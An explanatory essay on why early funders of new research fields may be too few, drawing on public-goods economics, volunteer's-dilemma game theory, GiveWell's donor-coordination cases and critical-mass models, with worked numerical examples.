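# Why early funders of new research fields may be too few, and what funders can do about it

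## What does an early funder of a research field pay for?

A research field is a group of researchers who share questions, methods, meetings, journals and jobs. Government grants, university posts and learned societies support established fields. Before a field gets this support, it usually goes through a period when it has few results and often no name. An early funder is a person or organization that pays for the work during that period, before most people accept the field's value and before other money is available. For example, the Rockefeller Foundation funded work in the 1930s that later became molecular biology.

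Field-building is spending meant to create or expand a field rather than to buy one result. A charity that pays a laboratory to test a vaccine is buying a result, but it is building a field if it pays twenty doctoral students to learn the underlying science and brings them together every year with people who might hire them. Foundation staff also use the word more broadly. *Field Building for Population-Level Change* (Farnham, Nothmann and colleagues, 2020) defines a field as people and organisations working on a common social problem, such as tobacco or bail reform, and explicitly excludes academic subjects.

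### How a topic becomes a field

In 2005 the sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross proposed an account of how "scientific/intellectual movements" emerge and succeed, which other sociologists have since extended. Such a movement is a collective effort to pursue a research programme "in the face of resistance from others in the scientific or intellectual community" (quoted in Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements*, 2014). It is more likely to emerge when high-status researchers are unhappy with the direction of their subject. It is more likely to succeed when funding, jobs and prestige are within reach, when members have places to meet recruits (laboratories, conferences, research retreats, departments), and when they relate their ideas to the concerns of neighbouring researchers.

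Money can directly provide the jobs and the meeting places. It does much less for the other conditions, since a donor can look for an eminent and discontented professor but can't easily make one. In an interview, *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser 2014), Frickel called new ideas "necessary but insufficient" and said the ideas that win are those whose champions organise support. He also conceded that case studies, on which the theory rests, don't generalise by themselves. The four conditions are best read as a list of what successful movements tended to have. They don't demonstrate that paying for those things produces a field.

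Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015), in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, looked for a sign that one can count. They drew each author as a point and linked any two who had written a paper together. Early on, the map of a topic consists of scattered islands. At some size one cluster takes in most of the authors, so that a chain of co-authors connects almost anyone to anyone else, and Bettencourt and Kaiser take this as the signal that a topic has become a field. The number of links grows as a power of the number of authors, N, so the average number of links per author is

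⟨k⟩ = 2E·N^(α−1)

where E and α are constants for each field. If α is above 1, the network thickens as people join. For string theory α is 1.36, which means that ten times as many authors gives each of them about 2.3 times as many links. If α equals 1, newcomers add nothing to the average, however many arrive. In the pair's earlier work only cold fusion had an exponent consistent with 1. All nine fields in the 2015 paper did form, though, so the measure can date a field's formation without telling a donor what brought it about.

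### What the money buys

Funders of young fields typically pay for workshops, conferences, fellowships, courses, professorships, centres and requests for proposals (public invitations to apply for money on a set topic), according to Luke Muehlhauser's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), written for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. His impression was that these "often work". He chose his cases partly for the quality of the written sources, which probably favours fields that grew large enough to attract historians. Journals belong on the list too, since Frickel and Gross treat money and opportunities for publication as the two fundamental resources, according to *R5* (2023), a set of reading notes on their 2005 paper.

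An early funder can pay for meetings, which are cheap, and for people, who cost more. In 2011 three foundations convened a meeting on nanoscience and neuroscience that became the catalyst for the BRAIN Initiative, a large research programme with public and private money, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Science Philanthropy’s Implications for American Leadership in Innovation*. Physics Today's *Philanthropies selectively mitigate damage from lost federal science funding* (2026) reports that the Moore Foundation set aside $55 million for some 400 postdoctoral researchers, and that the Simons Foundation is paying $45 million towards three years' salary for 55 junior faculty. That is about $140,000 per postdoc and $820,000 per faculty post. Both programmes were meant to protect existing fields from federal cuts, but a new field would face similar prices. Twenty postdocs and five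 junior faculty would cost a little under $7 million.

That sum leaves out laboratories. A university that hires a scientist normally provides a start-up package to equip their research. *Science, Philanthropy, and American Leadership* (Conn, Cowhey and colleagues, 2023) puts these packages at "low to mid seven figures" in the sciences. Five of them could cost more than all the salaries combined, so a field that needs laboratories is much more expensive to start than one that doesn't.

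Some donors pay for permanent institutes or shared equipment instead. The Kavli Foundation endows institutes with up to $15 million, which at the usual 5 per cent payout yields up to $750,000 a year for members to spend on any idea within the field. The Sloan Foundation put an initial $8 million into the Sloan Digital Sky Survey. The survey has since run for over 25 years on government and philanthropic money, and its data are open to other astronomers.

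### Costs that do not come back

If this work succeeds, the findings appear in journals and the methods in textbooks. Published knowledge is close to what economists call a public good, because one person can use it without using it up and it is hard to keep others from using it. Benefits that reach people who did not pay for them are called spillovers. A charitable funder wants spillovers, but they also let those who enter the field later benefit from the early work without paying for it.

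Early funders also pay to search for topics and researchers. Hirschhorn and Gilmore (2004), in *Ideas in Philanthropic Field Building*, advise foundations to do this continuously by assigning staff to particular sources, comparing what they hear in groups, and watching who is entering or leaving an area. They wrote mainly about social programmes such as hospices, but the work is much the same in science. According to Conn and his co-authors, the Heising-Simons Foundation has its staff pick very specific topics, then invites researchers to a roundtable to define approaches and see who might pursue them. Most of what a searcher looks at presumably turns out not to be useful. Once someone has named a good topic and listed able people to work on it, the next funder can use that information for free.

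An early funder also pays for projects that fail. Adam Falk, president of the Sloan Foundation, said in the National Academies' *The Endless Frontier* (2020) that tolerance for risk means "a tolerance for actual failure", and that foundation boards "often love risky things that are guaranteed to succeed". Another speaker compared philanthropic money to venture capital, but a venture capitalist covers its failures with gains from the successful companies it partly owns, whereas a foundation owns no part of a field.

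An early funder's bill can grow, as it did for the Allen Telescope Array, an instrument to search for signals from other civilisations. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the company's former chief technology officer, Nathan Myhrvold, gave over $30 million for it between 2002 and 2010. *Evaluating the Role of Science Philanthropy in American Research Universities* (Murray, 2012) reports that in 2008 California's budget deficits reduced support for the host laboratory, while federal funders cut their support because the array had missed its expected performance. Allen then gave more money.

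Training is a different kind of cost because the money does produce something, but the skills belong to the fellow, who may take them to another university or to a company. A move between universities is no loss to the field, though it is a loss to a funder who hoped for results from a particular centre. A move out of research is a loss to both the field and the funder.

The risk to a funder's reputation is harder to document. According to the reading notes on Frickel and Gross, the biggest risk for members of a movement is to their professional standing. The same presumably holds for a foundation officer who backs them, though there is less evidence for this. Unlike the funder's other losses, this one can turn into a gain, since a funder whose odd choice turns out well gets the credit.

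Universities also bear part of the early cost. Foundations usually pay a lower rate than the government towards overheads such as buildings and support staff. Sloan, for example, recently raised its rate from 15 to 20 per cent. Universities cover the difference from their own funds, and Conn and his co-authors found that some institutions limit the gifts they accept because they can't cover it.

### Companies, governments and foundations

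A company can use secrecy or patents to keep control of much of what it learns, and sell the products that result. According to Conn and colleagues, American firms spent $127 billion in 2021 on basic research, which seeks understanding with no use in view, and applied research, which has a practical aim. That was over a third more than the federal government's $92 billion. Companies will take large technical risks when they would keep the rewards. The chief scientist of one digital firm estimated that being a leader in quantum computing costs $200 to $300 million a year, with meaningful results in ten or so years. But most of this research stays inside the firm and follows its strategy. Business paid for only $4.9 billion of the $84 billion that US universities spent on research and development in 2021.

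A government can't keep published results to itself either, but it collects taxes on whatever growth follows at home, and it can wait for that growth. It tends to be cautious, though. Conn and his co-authors judge that much federal money goes to projects whose scientific risk researchers have already largely resolved, because budgets are tight and Congress scrutinizes spending. The exceptions are very large projects, such as the Human Genome Project, which cost over $3 billion and took 13 years. In the National Academies volume, Falk complained that, among smaller efforts, governments find it hard to support subjects that fall between agencies and can overlook emerging fields full of young scientists.

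Foundations get nothing they could sell from the research they fund. Murray describes a donor's return as altruism, "ornamentation or social capital". Because foundations answer to a board instead of voters or shareholders, they should be able to take risks that governments and companies refuse. Conn's team interviewed more than thirty research leaders, who consistently said that foundations do take such risks. These leaders have a stake in the answer, since many come from institutions that depend partly on such gifts. Conn himself used to run the Kavli Foundation.

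About two-thirds of both federal and philanthropic research money goes to biomedical and health fields, so donors don't offset the government's tilt toward those fields. Murray found in 2012 that science philanthropy went heavily to applied medical research. She separates gifts that fill gaps, such as the telescope array, from gifts that reinforce areas that are already well funded, such as David Koch's $100 million for a cancer institute at MIT. Only gap-filling gifts can be early funding. *Mapping Philanthropic Support of Science* (2022), a study of 3.6 million tax forms, found a few large foundations among many small funders, a strong preference for local recipients, and funding relationships that become more entrenched over time. Entrenched relationships may further handicap new fields, because researchers in a field that does not exist yet have none.

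Science philanthropy is nonetheless large. Conn and his co-authors estimate that it provided US universities and non-profit institutes with $21.5 billion for basic and applied research in 2021, equal to 42 per cent of what the federal government gave them for the same purpose and 8.2 per cent of all spending on such research in the country. The newest figure, from the Science Philanthropy Alliance's *Science Philanthropy Indicators Report 2026* (2026), is $27.0 billion in 2024, about 43 per cent of the federal government's $63.3 billion and so almost the same ratio as in 2021.

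These totals overstate what is available for new fields. They include the yield of old university endowments, which researchers have to estimate because universities don't publish it. Direct giving alone was $16.7 billion in 2021 and, based on Physics Today's percentages, roughly $17 billion in 2023. Nearly all the growth in the totals between those years is therefore in the estimated endowment yield.

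Philanthropy has usually funded the early stages of research, and government has funded its expansion. At Arizona State University, for instance, donors paid for the proof of concept of a compact X-ray laser, and large federal grants followed. Speakers at a May 2026 forum described this arrangement as increasingly strained, according to the Universities Research Association's *The Role of Philanthropic Investment in University Research* (2026), whose summaries were drafted with AI help. The federal share of basic research funding at universities and non-profit institutes had already fallen from 76 per cent in 1965 to 51 per cent in 2023, according to the Science Philanthropy Alliance (2025).

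### Three ways to have too few early funders

Under-provision means that people pay for less of something than would be best for everyone affected as a group. There are economic reasons to expect it wherever spillovers are large. In research fields, the term can refer to three different failures, and evidence that one occurs is little evidence that the others do.

Some worthwhile fields may never start. This would be the worst loss and is the hardest to observe, because a field that nobody founded has no journals to count. Federal and philanthropic money tends to go to similar areas, which is weak evidence that this happens, because gaps stay open if donors give where the government already gives. But some topics stay empty because people looked and found nothing, so a gap doesn't always mean that a worthwhile field was missed.

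Other fields may start late. Their dates can be compared, but measuring a grant's effect also requires estimating what would have happened without it. The Kavli Foundation reports that its institutes win federal grants significantly more often after using seed money to test an idea. This could be because early money speeds up research, but the result would be the same if seed money only weeded out bad ideas before anyone sent them to an agency.

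Other fields may start too small to last. In the nine fields Bettencourt and Kaiser studied, authors linked up into one network at sizes from 18 (H5N1 influenza) through 915 (string theory) to 6,285 (sustainability science), so a general rule about size would help little. Those are also the sizes at which the fields cohered, which may be well above or below the size at which a field could survive a funder's departure. Funders commonly do leave. Mark Raizen, a physicist at the University of Texas whose work depends mostly on philanthropy, told Physics Today that foundations "don't fund continuously", because an idea that has proved itself is no longer high-risk. Even with plenty of early funders, then, fields could die young if nobody paid for the years between the first good result and the first government grant.

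## Why would too few people pay to start a field?

The usual answer comes from a general theory of public goods that Paul Samuelson set out in a 1954 paper. According to *Fifty Years after Samuelson's “The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure”* (2009), critics attacked the paper, but public goods now appear in almost all economics textbooks.

### From public goods to research

Only one person can eat a given loaf of bread, so bakers should keep baking until the next loaf is worth no more than its cost to whoever would eat it. A published theorem is different because everyone can use it at once. Another dollar spent on theorems is worth the sum of what it is worth to each person, and spending should rise until

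b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ = c

where bᵢ is person i's gain from one more unit and c is what the unit costs. Someone who decides alone considers only their own b and stops much sooner. Suppose an extra dollar is worth 1/G dollars to each of ten people, where G is the total already spent, in millions. One of them might spend the first million, but after that nobody has a selfish reason to add anything. Together they ought to spend ten million.

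People don't always pay too little for public goods. The economist Lynne Kiesling (2006) points out that anyone whose own gain exceeds the cost will pay, and that it does no harm if others benefit too. In the example, this is true of the first million but not of the other nine. Starting a field, however, is closer to a single lump of spending, so one payer with enough to gain can remove the shortfall entirely. How concentrated the benefits are therefore matters a lot.

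Richard Nelson applied the theory to science in 1959, in "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research". He argued that the results of basic research are often useful in unexpected areas. Louis Pasteur, for example, was studying chicken cholera when he accidentally gave some birds a weak strain. They recovered, and when he later gave them a fresh culture they stayed healthy, so he investigated why. A firm with one product can use few unexpected discoveries like this, while a firm with many products can use more and so has more reason to pay for basic research, though it still can't use them all.

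*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) gave a fuller account of why private firms would spend too little on research. Firms can't insure themselves against failure, because an insurer can't tell bad luck from lack of effort. They also can't charge for everything their research makes possible. A firm that discovers that a metal resists heat would have to charge the metal's users, any chemist prompted to test related metals, and anyone who benefits from what the chemist finds. No workable patent law could trace all of these benefits. Knowledge also costs almost nothing to share, so any price above zero discourages some people who would have gained from it.

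Arrow expected the shortfall to be worst in basic research, whose only product is an input to further research, because its value is harder to predict and harder to charge for. He also thought, more tentatively, that even a perfect royalty system would favour small inventions over big ones. An inventor who cuts a product's cost slightly can charge manufacturers the whole saving, but one who cuts it drastically earns more by letting the price fall so that people buy more, which leaves buyers with part of the gain.

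He also points out that at the start of an inquiry, as in a new field, it is hard to tell which lines of work are best, so it makes sense to try many and gradually drop the less promising ones. A failed project helps by showing everyone else where not to look, but its funder can't charge them for that information.

Hausmann and Rodrik (2002), in *Economic Development as Self-Discovery*, described a similar problem among entrepreneurs in poor countries. The only way to find out whether a country can produce cut flowers or soccer balls cheaply is to set up a firm. In their model, the productivity of each untried product is a random number between 0 and 1. After m trials, the best product found has an expected productivity of m/(m+1), which is a half after one trial, three quarters after three and nine tenths after nine. Each further trial helps the country, but by less than the one before.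 The pioneer, however, earns a profit only until imitators arrive. If they arrive at once, nobody runs a trial, and if they arrive fairly soon, too few people do. If they stay away for a very long time, too many people run trials because they are all competing for a monopoly.

Later funders can copy an early funder's choice of topic and people in much the same way. But unlike an entrepreneur, a charity doesn't lose profits to imitators, so the model describes companies and investors much better than foundations.

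Hausmann and Rodrik also explained why direct evidence is hard to get. If fear of copying stops people from investing, most of the investments that do take place will be hard to copy, so a survey of them will find little copying.

### Funders who want a return

Suppose it costs $10 million to test whether a new field is worth having, and the test has a 20 per cent chance of success. Success would be worth $200 million, shared equally among ten firms in an industry that might use the results. Together the firms would expect to gain 0.2 × $200 million = $40 million from the test. Each firm's share of that is $4 million, so no firm would pay for the test alone, because it would expect to lose $6 million.

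If the ten firms split the cost, each would expect to come out $3 million ahead. But a firm that stayed out while the other nine paid would expect the full $4 million, and all ten know this.

The result depends on there being ten firms. A firm that would get more than a quarter of the benefit would expect more than $10 million and would pay by itself, as Kiesling argues. If three firms shared the benefit equally, each would expect about $13 million, and any of them could profitably go first.

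These calculations also leave out risk. A firm that can afford only one such test has a four in five chance of losing its money. If it ran ten independent tests, the chance of losing on all ten would be only about 11 per cent. Arrow thought that large companies with many small projects were the best private answer to this problem, though an imperfect one. A small foundation that can fund only one new field is in the same position as the firm with one test.

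### Funders who count everyone's benefit

Suppose we replace one of the ten firms with an altruist, meaning a funder that gives other people's gains the same weight as its own. The altruist counts the whole $40 million, so it pays the $10 million unless it has a better use for the money. It is an extreme case of Nelson's firm with many products, because it counts the gains from every surprise, whoever benefits.

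Arrow's argument therefore gives little reason to expect foundations to hold back. He concluded that the government, or some other body that doesn't depend on profit, should pay for research, and observed that this had always happened to some extent. In *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, Nelson (2006) looked back on both papers and objected to treating universities and public programmes as mere repairs to a failing market. He thought explaining one institution by the failure of another was incomplete at best. By the same reasoning, the weakness of markets can't explain a shortage of philanthropic money.

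A second altruist makes no difference if the two have the same values. Suppose each has $10 million and thinks the best alternative grants are worth $2 per dollar spent. If either one pays for the field, the field is worth $40 million and the other donor's grants are worth $20 million, for a total of $60 million. Neither minds which of them pays. They have to talk so that they don't both pay or both wait, but neither has any reason to mislead the other.

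Real donors also have other motives. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali, May 9, 2016* (2016), Ali, an economist, distinguished donors who care only about outcomes from those who enjoy giving itself (which economists call a "warm glow") and those who want to look generous. Donors who enjoy giving have less reason to leave it to others, but those who want to look generous presumably gain little from funding a field that few people have heard of.

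### Altruists who disagree

Free riding comes back when altruists want different things. Suppose the same two donors, with $10 million each, both value the field at 40 and their own next-best grants at 2 per dollar, but each now values the other's next-best grants at only 0.5 per dollar. One might care most about schools and the other about wild animals.

If the first donor pays for the field, it gets 40 from the field and 5 from whatever the second donor funds, for a total of 45. If the second donor pays, the first gets 40 plus 20 from its own grants, or 60. If neither pays, the first gets 20 plus 5, or 25. Each donor would rather pay than leave the field unfunded, but would much rather the other paid. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Philanthropic coordination* describes how this can lead both donors to give to their second-favourite charities, leaving the favourite they share with nothing.

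*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analyses this situation as a game in which a single volunteer can supply something that benefits the whole group, and everyone loses if nobody volunteers. Each player does best to pay if nobody else will, and to hold back if somebody will. The game has stable outcomes in which exactly one person pays, but the players have no way to settle who it will be. If they are all alike and can't communicate, the only stable outcome that treats them alike is for each to pay with the same probability, which game theorists call a mixed equilibrium.

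To find that probability, let n be the number of donors and q the chance that any one of them holds back. A donor who pays gets 45. A donor who holds back gets 25 if all the others hold back too, which happens with probability qⁿ⁻¹, and 60 otherwise. Donors will leave the choice to chance only if both options are worth the same to them:

45 = 25·qⁿ⁻¹ + 60·(1 − qⁿ⁻¹)

This gives qⁿ⁻¹ = 15/35. The chance that all n donors hold back is qⁿ, or

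(15/35)^(n/(n−1))

A donor ends up 15 worse off if it pays, and 35 worse off if nobody pays, than if someone else pays. With two donors, each pays about 57 per cent of the time, and the chance that nobody pays is 18 per cent. With ten, each pays only about 9 per cent of the time, so the chance that nobody pays rises to 39 per cent. Adding donors doesn't change the 15 or the 35, because each newcomer brings $10 million that is worth 5 to everyone else, which raises all three payoffs by the same amount.

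Each of the two donors can expect 45 from this guessing game, the same as it would get by simply paying. If each put in $5 million, both would get 40 + 10 + 2.5 = 52.5.

The calculations so far assume that if two donors pay, the surplus $10 million still does some good in the field, worth 5 to each donor. Other assumptions change the results considerably.

| If more than one donor offers to pay | Chance that nobody pays, two donors | Chance that nobody pays, ten donors |
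|---|---|---|
| Each surplus gift adds 5 | 18% | 39% |
| Surplus gifts go to waste | 25% | 46% |
| One donor, drawn by lot, pays and the others keep their money | 7% | 19% |

Donors can lower the risk that nobody pays by arranging for only one of them to pay, but the risk still grows with the size of the group. Bergstrom (2012) proved this for the general case in *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma*.

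Foundations don't choose at random, and they can often see what other foundations are doing. Weesie (1994), in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, showed that when players can watch each other, each decides how long to wait in the hope that somebody else will act. Such waiting would delay the start of a research field, which is a milder failure than the field never starting.

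Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) also found evidence in *Let Me, or Let George?* that some people like to go first. They put volunteers in groups of two to eight and gave everyone except one member $10. Any of the others could give up a small sum so that this member got nearly as much as the rest, and only the first to offer would pay. People could offer at once, wait until the last moment of a 30-second window, or not offer. Between 15 and 36 per cent offered at once, which makes sense only for someone who wants to do the good deed personally. The share was highest when helping cost $1 and the experimenters announced who had helped, and lowest when it cost $4 and helpers stayed anonymous. Between 17 and 42 per cent wouldn't help even when nobody else could.

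If foundations behaved like this, a large group of them would probably include at least one eager to go first. If 15 per cent of funders were eager, the chance that none of ten would be is about 20 per cent, and at 36 per cent it is about 1 per cent. But $10 million is far more than $4 in a laboratory, and eagerness fell as the cost rose. Bergstrom and his co-authors also thought that eager volunteers solve the problem only where a few contributors are enough. One grant may be enough to test a field, but keeping it going usually takes more.

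### The giver's dilemma

GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, ran into this problem with real donors. In GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014), its co-founder Holden Karnofsky imagined two donors, Alice and Bob, each willing to give a charity everything it needs. If either finds out that the other will pay, they can give their own money to something else, so both have a reason to hide their plans and wait. Karnofsky preferred that they be honest and split the cost, which gives each donor 52.5 in the example above.

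That year a donor had told GiveWell that they planned to give $1 million to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worm infections. GiveWell thought SCI should raise at most $6.3 million, and the donor thought $8.3 million. If GiveWell had taken the gift into account and directed $1 million less to SCI, the charity would have ended up with $6.3 million and the gift would have added nothing. If the donor had kept quiet until the end of the season, SCI would have ended up with $7.3 million. They settled on a target of $6.8 million, so telling GiveWell in advance halved the gift's effect.

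The following year GiveWell advised Good Ventures, a foundation funded by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna that was rich enough to fill all the funding gaps of GiveWell's top charities. In *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015), GiveWell staff worried that if Good Ventures filled them all, other donors would learn to avoid the causes it liked. They recommended $44.4 million, which covered the most urgent gaps and came to about half of what they thought would suit individual donors. GiveWell dropped this approach in 2016.

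Ali thought the worry was reasonable, but that donors might take a couple of years to notice that their gifts made no difference. Hoffman, in *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, was less convinced. He asked why a large foundation should start bargaining with small donors who hadn't yet tried to exploit it, and argued that a fair share should reflect the difference in size. Funders are also sometimes right to step back. In GiveWell's follow-up post on the dilemma, staff were much more willing to offset a donor's gift when a charity had run out of good uses for money than when they preferred another charity. A new field with a dozen researchers may run out of good uses for money quickly.

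All of these charities already had many supporters. GiveWell's staff noted that other donors' incentives matter less when a project has no other likely supporters, which is usually the case for a new field. The volunteer's dilemma arises only if at least two donors already prefer funding the field to their best alternative. If only one does, it has nobody to wait for, so it pays. Free riding among altruists is therefore probably less of a danger when a field has no supporters than a few years later, when it has several and each hopes another will pay for the next stage.

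This argument assumes that people outside a field can use its findings. Some economists think scientific knowledge is mostly a contribution good, meaning that it mainly benefits people who also contribute to it, because using it takes an insider's skill. If they are right, people gain less from free riding.

### Reasons that have nothing to do with free riding

A funder may simply think the idea is bad. In the examples, the field is worth 40 because it has a 20 per cent chance of being worth 200. A donor whose other grants are worth 2 per dollar should pay only if the chance is above 10 per cent, since 0.1 × 200 = 20, which is what the same money would achieve elsewhere. A donor who puts the chance at 8 per cent will refuse, even if they count everyone's benefit and know that nobody else will pay. Sensible people can easily disagree by that much about a field with no results. The sceptic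 may be right, in which case the lack of money isn't under-provision.

Even the 20 per cent figure is somewhat artificial. *The Economics of Invention* (Nelson, 1959) described invention as something people often do under great uncertainty. By 2006 Nelson thought that neither he nor Arrow had understood the problem with treating this uncertainty as a set of well-behaved probabilities. In many cases the people involved hadn't even imagined the path that events took, let alone given it a probability. Arrow had also pointed out that buyers of information can't know what it is worth until they have it, so they may go by the average value of similar information in the past. A new field has no such average, so a funder may well judge it by the established subject it most resembles.

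Large funders also make their decisions through employees. Suppose a grant officer would gain r in standing if a project succeeded and lose d if it failed. With a 20 per cent chance of success, backing the project benefits the officer only if 0.2r is greater than 0.8d, so the credit for a success must be more than four times the blame for a failure. Otherwise the officer will turn down a grant that costs $10 million and returns $40 million on average. If every foundation works this way, they could all turn down the same field even if none of them hoped another would pay.

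This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it beyond Adam Falk's remark about foundation boards that want their risks to be safe. Arrow cited Charles Hitch, a colleague at the RAND Corporation, for the view that governments are biased against risky inventions. But Hitch's comment, printed after Arrow's paper, describes a pressure in the other direction. Before the Second World War, companies that wanted to sell a new aircraft to the US Army built prototypes with their own money, and the army tested them against each other. Later the Air Force chose between drawings and paid for the development itself. This encouraged companies to be optimistic, and the Air Force tended to favour the most optimistic proposals. A grant application is much more like a drawing than a prototype, so a grant officer who fears failure might still fund projects that promise too much.

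If foundations promised not to blame their officers for failures, the officers would have less reason to choose carefully. Arrow's objection to insuring research applies here too, because the promise would in effect insure the officers against failure.

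## Is the obstacle free riding or a missing critical mass?

The idea that science is a contribution good comes from the biochemist Terence Kealey and the economist Martin Ricketts. In *Modelling science as a contribution good* (2014), they argue that a researcher thinking of entering a new field faces little danger from copiers if using a paper takes an insider's skill. The larger danger is that too few others will join, because their work makes the newcomer's own work worth doing.

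Much of their evidence comes from technology. In the 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins asked laboratories how they had learned to build a new type of gas laser. Nobody he spoke to had managed it from written sources alone, even with blueprints. They had to visit a laboratory that already had one, and nearly every laboratory preferred to help people who had something to offer in return. Edwin Mansfield and his colleagues looked at 48 products that companies in New England had copied. On average, copying cost 65 per cent as much as developing the original and took 70 per cent as long. That still saves the copier about a third of the money, so it doesn't show that inventors have nothing to fear.

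### From a prisoner's dilemma to a coordination game

Kealey and Ricketts begin with two researchers who each decide whether to contribute. Contributing costs c. The stock of knowledge is worth H(1) to each user if one of them has contributed, and H(2) if both have. In the textbook case of a public good, one contribution is worth less to the contributor than it costs (H(1) < c), two are worth more to each researcher than one researcher's cost (H(2) > c), and the second adds less than it costs (H(2) − H(1) < c). Setting c = 10, H(1) = 6 and H(2) = 12 meets all three conditions. One researcher then gets:

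| | Public good | Contribution good |
|---|---|---|
| Both contribute | 12 − 10 = 2 | 12 − 10 = 2 |
| Only this researcher contributes | 6 − 10 = −4 | 6 − 10 = −4 |
| Only the other researcher contributes | 6 | 0 |
| Neither contributes | 0 | 0 |

With a public good, staying out is better whatever the other researcher does: 6 beats 2, and 0 beats −4. So neither contributes, although both would be better off if both did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. With a contribution good, a researcher who stays out gets nothing from the other's work. Contributing is better if the other contributes (2 against 0), and staying out is better if the other stays out (0 against −4). This is a coordination game, in which both outcomes are stable and the researchers need only enough confidence in each other to reach the good one. If p is the chance that the other contributes, contributing is worthwhile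 when

2p − 4(1 − p) > 0

which means that p must be above two thirds.

Most knowledge lies between these extremes. Suppose an outsider can get a fraction θ of H(1). Free riding returns once θ·H(1) is greater than H(2) − c, which in this example happens when θ is above one third. Below that threshold, a higher θ still raises the confidence each researcher needs, from 67 per cent when θ is 0 to 83 per cent when θ is 0.2.

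Some fields don't need outside help to get started. If a single contribution is worth more than the effort and money it takes, and little of the benefit goes to others, each researcher will contribute regardless of what the others do.

### What a push would cost

With many researchers, the benefit to each one rises with the number who take part. Below some number, n\*, everyone loses money, and above it everyone gains and newcomers arrive unprompted. In one version of the model

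n\* = c²/a³

where c is the cost of taking part and a is the researchers' ability. Halving the cost divides the threshold by four, and doubling ability divides it by eight. The exact powers come from a formula that Kealey and Ricketts chose for convenience, but a funder can still draw the general lesson that cheap shared tools and very able first recruits bring the threshold closer.

The cost of reaching it is easiest to see in a simpler example. Suppose a researcher's place costs $1 million a year and brings in $0.1 million for every other researcher in the field. A lone researcher loses the whole million. Two lose $0.9 million each, and places go on losing money until there are eleven researchers, when each brings in exactly what it costs. If one researcher joins each year, the field's total loss is $1 million in the first year, peaks at $3 million in the fifth and sixth, and is back to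 $1 million in the tenth. The sum over the ten years is

1.0 + 1.8 + 2.4 + 2.8 + 3.0 + 3.0 + 2.8 + 2.4 + 1.8 + 1.0 = 22

so a funder who covers the losses pays $22 million. After that the field pays for itself.

Recruiting faster is cheaper. The losses come to $11 million over five years if two researchers join each year, but there are none to cover if all eleven start together. The only difficulty then is persuading each of them that the other ten will come.

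If growth continues at one researcher a year, the members' combined profits reach $22 million in the sixteenth year, but the funder gets none of that money. Everyone who might later join would like somebody else to pay for the first ten years. So even if researchers don't free ride, the people who might finance the push can. Kealey and Ricketts consider recovering a subsidy by taxing the scientists who benefit, but doubt that a loose community with no formal government could collect the tax.

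### Two kinds of advice

If a field produces a public good, its positions never pay for themselves, however many there are. The field needs support indefinitely, so if a funder leaves, even after thirty years, the field is lost unless another funder takes over. But each year's money buys that year's results, so a small grant still does some good.

If a field produces a contribution good, the funder can leave once the field has passed the threshold, but funding that ends sooner fails to establish it. In the example, a funder who gives up after five years has spent $11 million, half of the full cost. The five researchers in the field at that point each lose $0.6 million a year, so they leave too. They keep their training and their papers survive, but the field ends. Small donors acting separately therefore achieve little, which is one reason to use conditional pledges that bind each donor only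 if enough others join.

The contrast is less sharp in the fuller version of the model, where researchers differ in ability. A field that has passed its threshold grows until its least able member just breaks even. This leaves the field too small, because people deciding whether to join ignore what they would add to everyone else's work. The standard remedy is a lasting subsidy equal to that extra benefit. Kealey and Ricketts derive such a subsidy but are wary of it. Every scientist gains when the field grows, so scientists would probably press for too much money, and raising the taxes to pay for the subsidy has its own costs.

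### Pushes that lasted

Kealey and Ricketts's historical examples are mostly learned societies. A group of aristocrats founded the Accademia dei Lincei in Rome in 1603, and it collapsed soon after its leader, Federico Cesi, died in 1630. The Royal Society in London, founded in 1660 with the help of Robert Boyle's wealth, still exists. They think the Royal Society reached critical mass and the Accademia didn't. But rich patrons helped both societies, and two cases can't show why one lasted.

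In a later chapter, *The Contribution Good as the Foundation of the Industrial Revolution*, Kealey and Ricketts argue that if free riding had been the danger, we should expect societies to have expelled members for it. In 1785 Erasmus Darwin falsely claimed credit for a heart treatment that William Withering had discovered. Both belonged to the Lunar Society, a club of inventors and scientists in the English Midlands, which kept Darwin as a member. This fits their account, though a small group of friends might have other reasons not to expel anyone.

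Larger programmes give better evidence that the effects of a funding push can last after the money ends. *The impact of R&D policies* (Fornaro, 2026) describes a study of the Science Cities, towns that the Soviet government filled with researchers. After public research funding stopped, these towns still had more highly skilled workers, more patents and higher salaries than similar towns.

During the Second World War, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development funded a very large programme of applied research. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, found that it set off clusters of technology companies and inventors that kept growing until at least the 1970s. According to NBER's *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs*, patenting in the most heavily funded places surged during the war, fell back to its old level afterwards, and then began a long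 rise. The rise was concentrated in counties that had already been patenting more in the same technologies.

We would expect this if money works best on groups already close to a threshold. It is less encouraging for anyone who wants to start from nothing. The American push also wasn't strictly temporary, since the federal government kept funding research on a large scale during the Cold War.

### Can a funder see the threshold?

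The advice to fund a field until it reaches the threshold and then stop is useful only if a funder can tell where the threshold is. Kealey and Ricketts don't try to locate it, even for the Industrial Revolution, which they attribute to the number of researchers passing a critical point.

Kenna and Berche (2010), in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, estimated thresholds for university research groups from the scores that expert panels gave British groups in 2008. In most subjects, average quality rose with group size up to a certain point and then levelled off. They attribute this to large groups splitting into parts, whereas everyone in a small group can work with everyone else. They put the critical mass at half the size where the levelling off begins, which gave 2 or fewer in pure mathematics, about 6 in applied mathematics, 13 in physics and 20 (±4)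 in medical sciences.

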